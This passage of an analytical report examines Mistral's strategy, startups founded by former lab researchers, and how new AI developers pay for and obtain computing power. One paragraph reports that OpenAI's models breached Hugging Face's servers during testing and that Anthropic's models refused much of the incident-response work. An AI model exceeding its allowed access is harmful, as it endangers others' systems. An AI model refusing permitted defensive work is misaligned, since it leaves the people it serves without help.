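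Mensch called the episode "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about" in an interview for *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026). Stock said in October that "business continuity" was the top request from customers in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare, who worried about losing access to closed models. Both men have an interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. A bank that runs Large 4 on its own servers can keep using it whatever Washington or Mistral decides.

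The restriction probably strengthened demand that already existed. ASML had invested nine months earlier, and Mistral made its $80 million forecast in April. Samsung invested after the restriction, but the timing doesn't show how much the restriction influenced its decision.

Buying from Mistral does not remove the dependence on America either. The company trains on Nvidia chips and still uses some American cloud services. In *‘Getting control where we can’* (Gerut, 2026), Lacroix argued for European control over AI, though most of the chips come from the United States. If Washington restricted chip sales to Europe, customers could keep using the models they had downloaded, but Mistral would struggle to train better ones.

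### A frontier developer or a protected supplier?

Critics say that Mistral has given up its original aim. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, an article on the French site Developpez, describes the company as a direct rival to OpenAI that lost ground because it lacked computing power and money, then turned to selling digital sovereignty. Mistral's own statements partly support this. Its announcement of the 2026 funding round argues that the question used to be who could build the most powerful model, but organisations now ask how to use AI without surrendering control. Mistral's home page, *#1 in Sovereign AI*, claims first place in a category that excludes most of its stronger competitors.

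In June, Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* made a more sympathetic version of the argument. It did not expect Mistral to win a race to build the biggest model, but argued that businesses would come to want the same security, predictability and control from AI as from their other software. On this view, Mistral moved to a market where it had a real advantage.

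Mistral is partly protected from competition, because some European customers will accept a weaker model to avoid an American supplier, and public investors have reasons to back it besides profit. But around 40% of its revenue comes from outside Europe, including the United States. Its American customers have little reason to fear American export controls, so they must value something else, such as customisation or the ability to run models themselves.

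Chinese developers offer that ability too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face during testing. Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Mistral says customers need open models for this kind of emergency.

Stock argues that companies shouldn't trust Chinese models, because someone could alter them to leak secrets and governments might restrict them. Many European banks and ministries presumably agree, but Mistral's decision to host the Chinese model GLM-5.2 suggests that some of its customers disagree. Any other European cloud company could host Chinese models too. Mistral is therefore best protected from competition when buyers rule out both American and Chinese suppliers.

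Mistral denies that it has left the race. The company says the new capital will "significantly expand" its frontier research. According to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026), Mensch said on French radio in October that Mistral was only a few months from catching up with the American giants, and he attributed Large 4's progress to far more computing power.

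The forecast looks much too optimistic for a model that scores 26 when Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58. The explanation is more plausible. A company that had abandoned frontier research probably wouldn't have trained a trillion-parameter model from scratch, and the jump from Medium 3.5 suggests that Mistral had lacked chips more than skill. For now, though, Mistral is a real model developer that sells mainly to customers who don't need the best model.

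The new money gives Mistral a chance to change that, but only briefly. On the assumptions used earlier, staying six months behind a leader takes between $2.9 billion and $6.5 billion of R&D compute a year. The 2026 round raised about $3.5 billion, some of it for expansion abroad. Once that is spent, Mistral would need to fund its research from sales. Even if it meets its revenue forecast, its sales would cover only about a third of the lower figure, before paying salaries.

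## What have startups founded by departing lab researchers achieved?

Mistral's founders raised their first €105 million soon after leaving DeepMind and Meta, before they had a product. Two years later Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for a company that also had no product yet. Several other prominent researchers have left large laboratories and raised a billion dollars or more.

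Six of these startups had raised a total of roughly $18 billion by early December 2026. Only Reflection AI and Murati's Thinking Machines Lab are publicly known to have released general-purpose models, and both companies are far behind the leaders. The other four are pursuing a different method or a narrower goal.

| Company | Founders and former employer | Launch or first funding | Money raised | Latest known valuation | Computing partner | General-purpose models |
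|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy (OpenAI), Daniel Gross | June 2024 | About $8 billion | $32 billion, April 2025 | Google, Nvidia | None known |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati (OpenAI) | February 2025 | $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | $12 billion, July 2025 | Nvidia | Four, from Inkling (July 2026) to Inkling 2 Mini (November 2026) |
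| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou (DeepMind) | Early 2024 | About $4.6 billion | $25 billion before new money, spring 2026 | SpaceX, Nebius | Beam 1.0 (October 2026) |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun (Meta) | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion before new money | None known | None known |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver (DeepMind) | 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | None known | None known |
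| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le (Google) | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | Undisclosed | Alphabet | None known |

The figures for AMI Labs and Ineffable come from the forecasting site FutureSearch, which cites press reports. Two larger amounts are less certain than they appear in the table. NVIDIA (2026) confirmed making a "substantial investment" in SSI but gave no amount. Sina Finance's *NVIDIA promises to invest $5 billion in a company* (2026) attributes the widely quoted $5 billion to insiders, and Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) attributes it to Reuters.

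According to Reflection AI's list of press coverage, the company's chief executive confirmed the valuation in its latest round. The usual figure for the size of that round, about $2.5 billion, comes from data providers. Without these two amounts, the total falls to about $10.5 billion.

### Thinking Machines before its first model

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and launched Thinking Machines five months later. By then the company had hired about 30 researchers and engineers from competitors including OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, according to *Thinking Machines Lab*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The hires included John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, and Barret Zoph, a former OpenAI vice president for post-training research.

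Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported in June that Thinking Machines had raised close to $2 billion in its seed round, the first large sale of shares in a startup. The company announced the round in July at a valuation of $12 billion, which is the $10 billion valuation plus the new money. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the rival chipmakers Nvidia and AMD invested. WBU's *Mira Murati’s AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12 billion*, a repost of a Reuters report, noted that the company had no products or revenue.

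Thinking Machines released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. It lets customers fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on their own examples. Customers submit training jobs over the internet, and the company supplies the computing power. At first, Tinker offered only other developers' models, so the company had a product to sell well before it finished a model of its own.

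In March 2026 Nvidia made what the companies called a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines, and the two agreed to deploy one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data centre of that size costs about $8.5 billion a year, more than four times Thinking Machines' seed round. The deal is therefore better evidence of how much computing power the company hopes to use than of how much it can afford.

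### Inkling and its successors

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026, 17 months after the company launched. The model has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Thinking Machines pre-trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

By the rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek's models, Thinking Machines' pre-training run took about 1.1×10²⁵ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek's V4-Pro and about 1/45 of the estimate for Grok 4. At V4-Pro's estimated rental cost per operation, the run would have cost about $18 million, less than 1% of the seed round. If the final run used 10–23% of R&D compute, as at OpenAI and MiniMax, all R&D compute would still have cost under $200 million.

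Money therefore probably wasn't the main limit on Inkling. Time may have been, since a new team has to build its data pipelines and training software before it can use a large cluster well. The company may also have had trouble getting enough chips.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote in *Inkling* (2026) that its model was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The company recommended Inkling as a base for customisation because it handles images and audio, lets users control how long it reasons, and works with Tinker. In one demonstration, Inkling wrote and ran its own fine-tuning job to produce a version that never uses the letter "e".

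Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reported that the company was focusing on customisation for now, rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. That was a sensible strategy, because its model couldn't have beaten theirs. But Thinking Machines was already training more powerful successors, so it apparently still hoped to catch the leaders.

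In the final phase of Inkling's training, the American startup Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese startup Moonshot. This is distillation, but Inkling still reaches the second stage of entry because Thinking Machines trained the model's weights from scratch.

Inkling did well at building web apps. On the Design Arena leaderboard, people compare pairs of apps without knowing which model made each one. Inkling scored 1257, level with Claude Opus 4.6 and 76 points below the top model, Claude Sonnet 5. If these scores work like chess ratings, people would prefer Sonnet 5's app to Inkling's only about 61% of the time.

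Two weeks after releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them per token. The company's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) attributes the model's performance to a better mix of training data, extra reinforcement learning in coding, and the use of Inkling as a teacher. Inkling-Small scored 40 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Inkling scored 41, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*. The smaller model did better on several coding and reasoning tests but had less factual knowledge.

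Inkling 2 Small followed on 5 November and scored 31. Artificial Analysis had made its index harder in late October, so the lower score doesn't mean the model is worse. On the revised index, Mistral Large 4 scores 26 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58. Thinking Machines was still far behind Anthropic, but it had passed Mistral with far less disclosed funding and a model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, compared with Large 4's 49 billion.

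The gap looks narrower in coding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) includes a test in which models try to speed up code that runs on graphics processors. The test has 69 tasks and a ten-hour limit, and each figure below is an average over four attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 |
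| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.25 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 54.25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 50.25 |

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beat Inkling 2 Small on four of the five other coding and research benchmarks for which Thinking Machines listed both scores, even though Thinking Machines chose which tests to publish. On one of the four, a set of scientific tasks in the terminal, DeepSeek's model solved 12.9% and Inkling 2 Small solved 5.7%. Thinking Machines, an American company with legal access to the newest Nvidia chips, was thus a little behind a small Chinese model in the area it had worked on most.

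*Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes Thinking Machines Lab's latest release, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. The model runs its middle layers three times for each token, which adds computation without adding parameters. It solves 48.2% of the tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE, more than any other open model with under 100 billion parameters. Inkling 2 Small solves 72.1%.

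Thinking Machines has clearly reached the second stage, and quickly. Inkling 2 Small probably isn't within six months of the frontier, since its overall score is little more than half that of Claude Opus 5.5. But the company has been releasing models for less than five months, and the second generation was a real improvement on the first.

### Reflection AI and its $150 million monthly rent

Reflection spent its first year building coding agents in secret. In October 2025, it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion and presented itself instead as an American answer to DeepSeek that would develop open models. It now says it aims to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and make it "accessible to everyone" (Reflection AI). Of the six startups, it is the one most clearly trying to match the leading developers of general-purpose AI.

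From July 2026, Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month for chips at Colossus II, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). That would come to $6.3 billion over the 42 months to the end of 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice. In July, Reflection also agreed to buy $1 billion of capacity from the cloud company Nebius, its second large deal in a month (Constantin, *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius*, 2026).

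These agreements add up to more than the $4.6 billion Reflection has raised. If it set aside $1 billion of that for Nebius and spent the rest on its $150 million monthly rent to SpaceX, the money would last about two years, with nothing left for salaries. Yet Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about 20 times as much each month.

Reflection released the weights of its first model, Beam 1.0, on 16 October. Beam has 501 billion parameters and scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, which made it tenth among open-weight models, according to FutureSearch. The best of them, from Xiaomi, scored 46. (Beam came out before the index changed, so its 30 may not be comparable with Inkling 2 Small's 31.)

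It is harsh to judge a new team's potential by its first model. The Colossus chips became available only in June, which left Reflection about four months to train and refine Beam. FutureSearch cites a report that Reflection planned a larger version for early 2027. But Chinese companies produced better open models with a few thousand chips, and Reflection could learn from several of their papers.

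Most of Reflection's customers are still prospective. It has an agreement with the US Department of Energy that covers 17 national laboratories, another to work on classified Pentagon networks, and a plan for a large data centre in South Korea. FutureSearch describes all of these as memoranda with no price attached.

On 10 October the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia, which had already put $800 million into Reflection, was discussing a further investment or a takeover. The talks were at an early stage and could still fail, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). The *Financial Times*' sources thought an agreement was possible within weeks, but none had become public by early December. The report of the talks relies on unnamed sources, and Reflection declined to comment.

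### Four bets on something else

SSI says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and it doesn't plan to sell chatbots along the way. Sutskever, who helped develop many of the methods behind today's models, says the company has found research "worthy of scaling up". Nvidia studied that research before investing and expects its chips to increase SSI's computing tenfold. Nvidia's investment is mildly encouraging evidence that the research is promising, but Nvidia also gains when a new customer commits to its chips, and hardly anyone else can check the research.

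LeCun left Meta after clashes over research direction. His startup, AMI Labs, is building world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, which became better than any human at the board game Go partly by playing against itself. At Ineffable, he is trying to build systems that learn from their own experience rather than mostly from human writing.

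Discovery Loop aims to solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering. Its agents repeatedly propose changes to the company's models and software, run experiments and keep what works. Dean (2026) reported in *Our Seed Round* that the company had completed more than 5,000 of these automated loops and had begun sharing early results with a few companies. Dean also wrote that its staff were at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, "based on various metrics", but this claim is hard to assess without knowing the metrics.

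None of these four companies has released a model that an outsider could compare with Claude or GPT. They haven't tried to enter frontier AI in the usual sense, so they shouldn't be counted as failed entrants. A world model, for example, might be a great success in robotics and still score badly on a coding test. Their funding doesn't make them successful entrants either. Investors put $1.1 billion into Ineffable because of their hopes for Silver's method, so the investment is weak evidence about whether a newcomer could catch up with OpenAI by using OpenAI's methods.

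Perhaps founders choose unusual methods because the usual one has become too expensive, in which case their choices might tell us something about barriers. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (November 2025) offers a different explanation, that many of them are working on areas they think the large laboratories have neglected. LeCun's dispute with Meta fits that explanation better. A founder could easily have both motives, and one who is raising money has good reason to talk about the neglected areas.

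If one of these bets produced a method that needed much less computing, it could also let in companies that can't afford today's training runs. SSI's experience so far suggests otherwise, since its next step with its new method was to ask for ten times as many chips.

### What a founder's reputation buys

A well-known founder can raise money before having anything investors can test. Fortune (2025) wrote that a $2 billion seed round for Murati was less implausible than it seemed, given investors' enthusiasm for AI startups "with a certain pedigree". It compared her with Sutskever, who had raised $1 billion for SSI within months of founding it. Investors could judge little besides these founders' records and the people they could attract.

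They also had the example of Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2021 and built one of the three leading companies. That precedent is encouraging but dated, because Anthropic's computing bill has grown about 90-fold since 2023.

Reputation also attracts staff. Discovery Loop received thousands of applications within a day of its launch. Its founders interviewed more than 400 people before they had an office, and had hired 43 by December. Reflection grew from about 60 people in autumn 2025 to about 230 by July 2026.

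Much of the knowledge needed to train a large model isn't in published papers. The earlier estimate that a company could match last year's leader with a few per cent of the leader's R&D compute assumed that the company already knew the leader's methods. The most direct way to learn those methods is to hire people who have used them. They can't legally take their former employer's code, but they will remember which kinds of experiment failed.

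Hiring is difficult because few people have led the training of a frontier model, most of them already work for companies that badly want to keep them, and they can choose whom to join. Salaries alone don't seem to be the obstacle. Cottier and colleagues valued a year of a developer's work at about $330,000. Even at ten times that, Discovery Loop's 43 people would cost $142 million a year, which the seed round would cover for more than eight years.

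A famous founder can also get chips that others would wait for. In April 2025 Google's cloud business agreed to sell SSI access to Google's AI chips, and Google's parent, Alphabet, invested in SSI the same week, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Alphabet later invested in Discovery Loop, whose four founders had all worked for Google, and agreed to provide the startup's computing for the first year. Through such investments, an incumbent can keep a share of what its former researchers build.

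The six startups are therefore a poor guide to the prospects of Quillon, the imaginary company with $1 billion, unless Quillon also has a founder like Dean. Without one, it would be much less likely to raise the billion. The shortage of such people might be a barrier even under Stigler's narrow definition, because an unknown newcomer has to pay more, or give up more of the company, to attract staff whom the incumbents already employ. The incumbents also train most of the people who could start a serious rival.

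### How larger companies hire teams back

Researchers who leave a lab for a startup can also leave the startup. Andrew Tulloch joined Thinking Machines from OpenAI, then went to Meta's superintelligence lab. In January 2026 Zoph returned to OpenAI with another founder, Luke Metz. SSI lost one of its three founders, Daniel Gross, to Meta in 2025, and Nvidia's announcement in 2026 named only Sutskever and Levy as its leaders.

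Departures hurt a startup more than they would hurt Google. If a startup's $12 billion valuation depends mainly on a small group of people, each departure reduces it and may make the next funding round harder to raise. But this effect is easy to exaggerate. Thinking Machines still released Inkling six months after Zoph left.

A larger company can also hire most of a startup's team at once. In an acqui-hire, it hires the founders and selected staff, pays the startup to license its technology, and leaves the existing investors owning the startup. The licence fee gives those investors some or all of their money back. Because the buyer doesn't take over the startup, it may avoid a long review by competition authorities. Microsoft, Amazon and Google made deals of this general kind with Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, respectively, in 2024, and Nvidia and Reflection reportedly discussed one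 among other options.

The market for such deals is active. In *Targets to Watch as AI Dealmaking Picks Up*, Pau described multibillion-dollar deals that Google and Meta made to get AI talent, and The Information listed more than 50 possible takeover targets.

Acqui-hires remove competitors, sometimes before the startup has released a strong model, but they also make it safer to fund a startup. Money spent on researchers' salaries is normally a sunk cost, and an acqui-hire lets investors recover part of it if the models don't sell, much as SpaceX recovered part of its spending on chips by renting them out. A high rate of acqui-hires could therefore go with many new startups and very few lasting rivals, in which case counting only funding rounds would overstate how open the frontier is.

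### Did the star founders run short of money?

Axios warned in November 2025 that star founders could stall, because competing at the frontier takes vast computing power, data and a tolerance for prolonged losses. It suggested that the giants might eventually buy promising startups that lacked resources.

So far these founders have had no trouble raising money. The six companies raised about $10.8 billion of their $18 billion after the article was published, if the reported amounts for SSI and Reflection are right. Three of the companies raised their first money in that period. Discovery Loop's round attracted more investors than it could take, including LeCun and more than 200 other individuals. Reuters reported on 2 December that the round was complete, only four months after Dean announced he was leaving Google.

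The warning holds up better as a claim about scale. On the earlier assumptions, staying six months behind a leader takes between $2.9 billion and $6.5 billion of R&D compute a year. The following figures show how long each company's total funding would last at that rate, as if it had spent nothing yet and had no other costs:

- SSI's $8 billion would last between 15 and 33 months.
- Reflection's $4.6 billion would last between 8 and 19 months.
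- Thinking Machines' $2 billion would last between 4 and 8 months, though Nvidia's undisclosed investment would extend this.

The six startups together have raised about as much as Anthropic spends on computing in five and a half months. The takeover prediction is still unresolved. Nvidia's talks with Reflection could lead to a takeover, but by a chipmaker rather than one of the laboratories the founders left. Nvidia has also done much to disprove the warning about cash. If the $5 billion figure for SSI is accurate, nearly half of the money these startups have raised since November 2025 came from Nvidia, which makes the chips they need.

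## How do new developers pay for and obtain computing power?

Nvidia invests in startups such as Thinking Machines, and some of that money returns to Nvidia when the startups pay for its chips. Other developers get money from venture capital, a parent company, a government, lenders or the stock market. These sources differ in who loses money when a developer fails, which largely determines who will fund a newcomer.

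### Venture capital, parent companies and governments

A venture capital fund buys new shares in a startup, which spends the money on staff and rented chips and never has to repay it. If the startup's models don't attract enough customers, the fund loses most of its investment, because a startup that rents its chips owns little it could sell. Funds accept this risk because one success on the scale of Anthropic covers the losses from many failures.

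A parent company can pay for a developer's computing power, as High-Flyer did for DeepSeek until June 2026. The parent's owners bear the loss if the models fail, but the parent may still have a use for the chips. But even very large companies are reaching the limit of what they can pay in cash. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

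Governments usually buy shares or lend alongside private investors, so taxpayers share any losses. State money has helped Mistral and DeepSeek, but the amounts are small by frontier standards. The whole Scaleup Europe Fund, one of Mistral's backers, would cover less than two months of Anthropic's spending on computing.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Suppose a chipmaker buys $1 billion of shares in Quillon, the imaginary startup, and Quillon spends the whole sum on chips that cost the chipmaker $300 million to make. The chipmaker gets its $1 billion back, so its stake in Quillon has cost it $300 million. If Quillon fails, the chipmaker loses that $300 million, while an ordinary investor would lose $1 billion. The chipmaker can therefore afford to back startups that a venture fund would reject.

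But this advantage depends on the chipmaker having chips to spare. If another customer would have paid $1 billion for the same chips, the chipmaker's real loss is the full $1 billion. During a shortage, a chipmaker has other reasons to invest, such as keeping a promising customer away from rival chips.

Established developers also raise money this way. Anthropic (2026) announced that when it listed its shares in November 2026, seven companies that make chips or memory or sell cloud computing bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price as the public. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

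### Renting by the hour or for years

Most startups rent computing power. According to FutureSearch, Ineffable has a deal with Google Cloud, and AMI Labs relies mainly on Nebius, a neocloud (a company that specialises in renting out AI chips). The table of startups in the previous section lists no supplier for either company.

*The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the rental market by contract length. Some customers rent by the hour or for less than three months. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. Large laboratories sign for four or five years and rent at least 50 megawatts of capacity at a time, enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

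With hourly rental, the provider bears the risk that its chips will stand idle. A long contract shifts that risk to the developer, which often has to buy capacity before it knows how many customers it will have, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explained. If the developer goes bankrupt, the provider gets its chips back but may have to rent them out for less. Leases that either side can end on 90 days' notice, such as SpaceX's, leave much of the risk with the provider.

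Providers protect themselves by asking for part of the rent in advance. SemiAnalysis found that smaller laboratories were agreeing to prepay more than 20% on contracts of over four years. At 20%, a startup renting $2 billion of computing a year for five years would have to pay a full year's rent, $2 billion, at the start.

### What $2 billion buys

Thinking Machines and Reflection have each raised a round of about $2 billion. If a startup spent that much on renting chips for one year, and nothing on salaries, the number it could get would be:

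chips = $2 billion ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760)

The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus II, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. In the table, a B200, which is a Blackwell chip, is equivalent to 2.27 H100s, based on the two chips' rated 8-bit speeds.

| Chip | Price per hour, autumn 2026 | Chips for a year | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus II |
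|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.74 | 83,000 | 83,000 | 5.6% |
| H200 | $6.53 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 2.3% |
| B200 | $9.52 | 24,000 | 54,000 | 3.6% |

The H100 price is the mid-October average for actual transactions in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which also gives a median advertised price of $3.53. The B200 price comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H200 price comes from the index provider Ornn, as quoted in SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026).

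The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it's odd that it costs more than twice as much. The two prices come from different indexes and dates, and the H100 index may include cheaper long contracts. A newcomer looking for a large cluster at short notice would probably end up with closer to 2% of Colossus II than 6%.

At 25% utilisation, even 83,000 H100s could perform only about 6.5×10²⁶ operations in a year, slightly more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4. If the final training run took 10–23% of that total, as at OpenAI and MiniMax, the released model would get only about 13–29% of the training compute of Grok 4, which is already more than a year old.

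### Borrowing against chips and data centres

A company with signed customer contracts can borrow much more than it could raise by selling shares. In August 2026, the neocloud CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan through a subsidiary to buy hardware for particular contracts, and those customers' payments repay the banks. Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026) points out that the loan lasts about five years while the contracts average three. The last two years of repayments therefore depend on finding new customers for ageing chips.

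Anthropic, which had little computing power in 2023, used a more elaborate version of this arrangement to finance its growth. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced almost $50 billion of debt connected with that plan, nearly all of it borrowed by other companies.

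About $34.5 billion of it pays for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which Broadcom helps to make:

1. Anthropic commits to lease more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company created for this deal, borrows the money from investors led by funds that Apollo manages.
3. AI XPV buys the systems in about 16 stages, so the debt grows only as the equipment arrives.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.
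5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. It then covers most lenders' remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion.

Broadcom's promise covers the $30 billion of senior debt, which AI XPV must repay first, but not the other $4.5 billion, which is junior debt. Suppose Anthropic defaulted when AI XPV still owed $20 billion of senior debt and all the junior debt, and the equipment sold for $12 billion. The senior lenders would receive that $12 billion plus $8 billion from Broadcom, and the junior lenders would receive nothing.

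The junior lenders charge 8.5% interest for taking this risk, while most of the senior lenders charge 5.75%. On the $24 billion borrowed at the lower rate, the difference is $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the senior lenders also benefit from being repaid first.

The data centres are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build sites with 1.43 gigawatts of power for computers. They rent the sites to Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic. Google partly protects the lenders if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site in New York State, the developer TeraWulf must finish the buildings and Fluidstack has a ten-year lease, but the debt still carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI's analyst suggests that lenders remain worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

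Epoch AI concluded from this case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Anthropic's promise to pay rent attracted lenders, and its suppliers made that promise more credible, so it didn't need $50 billion of its own. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028, for customers including OpenAI.

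The argument is convincing for Anthropic but weak evidence about newcomers. Lenders were willing to finance a company with billions in revenue and extremely fast growth. Few lenders would believe a startup with no revenue that promised five years of rent, and Broadcom would have little reason to guarantee that promise.

### Lenders became more cautious

Credit has tightened since Epoch AI published its study in August. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that some CoreWeave bonds yielded 15–16% in October, a sign that investors feared the company might not repay its roughly $50 billion of debt. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, citing The Information, reported that all four high-yield data-centre bonds that developers had issued since July sold at a discount. One of them financed a data centre for Meta, whose involvement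 had previously been enough to reassure investors.

By early November, some banks were reluctant to finance more AI deals, even ones backed by companies such as Google and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). This reluctance had developed within days, after a sharp fall in technology shares. Many lenders had also reached the limit of what they wanted to lend to the sector.

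Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from businesses other than AI data centres (quoted in Feeley, 2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*). That is probably an exaggeration, and SpaceX competes with the neoclouds for tenants. Nebius gave up on a high-yield bond in October but still obtained a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup.

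The leading developers could still raise money by listing on the stock market. In a listing, the public buys shares and bears the loss if the company fails, while the company has nothing to repay. Less than two weeks after the Reuters report, Anthropic raised about $118 billion for itself from its listing and the sale to its suppliers, enough to pay for almost three years of computing at its latest rate. SpaceX had raised $85.7 billion in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Z.ai and MiniMax, which are smaller developers, had also listed but raised far less.

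Tighter credit therefore widens the gap between the leaders and newcomers. A company that pays 15% on $1 billion of debt owes $150 million a year in interest, compared with $57.5 million at Anthropic's senior rate. Startups seldom borrow that much, but they rent computing power from neoclouds that do, and the neoclouds can pass the interest on in their prices.

### What is scarce when money is not

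SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month, found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals, so it has an interest in a busy market. It also reported that when it looked for just 64 Hopper chips, half the providers it asked had none, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

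Owners could therefore choose their customers and ask for longer contracts and bigger prepayments. Large laboratories were attractive customers because a neocloud can borrow against a five-year contract with one. These laboratories also renewed their leases on older chips, which kept those chips out of reach of smaller companies. Money still helped newcomers, but they had to pay more, pay earlier and commit for longer.

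Several shortages contributed. SemiAnalysis reported tight supplies of memory and of TSMC's advanced manufacturing capacity. Contract prices for DDR5, an ordinary type of server memory, were heading towards five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned projects as a result. Specialised memory now makes up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

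Power and construction take longer to fix. Building a gigawatt data centre takes about two years, so a newcomer that began one in December 2026 could expect to use it at the end of 2028. Sites with a power connection and permits are scarce, which is one reason Anthropic and Fluidstack worked with several developers at once. Even at these sites, electricity can arrive late. Oracle recently sent the developer of its New Mexico data centre a notice seeking to delay or escape its obligations because the power supply was behind schedule. Alderson argued in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026) that construction delays were widespread.

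Rental prices kept rising into the autumn. Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). By late November, the market had begun to weaken. Ornn's H200 price had fallen 16% from its peak two weeks earlier, SpaceX had cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to $10–12, and Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s.

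Musk said that deployments of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). This helps a startup that needs a few thousand chips more than it helps a developer planning a frontier training run. Musk has an interest in making this claim because his company rents out chips, but a large training run does need chips with fast connections between them.

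Unlike Epoch AI, an article in The Information described capital, rather than hardware, as the primary bottleneck. The article introduced a discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, neoclouds that have to raise money to build. Both views can be right about different companies. Anthropic, for example, can raise the money but then has to wait for the hardware. Epoch AI has estimated that much of the world's AI computing power is probably outside frontier developers' control, so a newcomer with enough money could bid for some of it, though few have that much.

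### Does supplier financing make entry look easier than it is?

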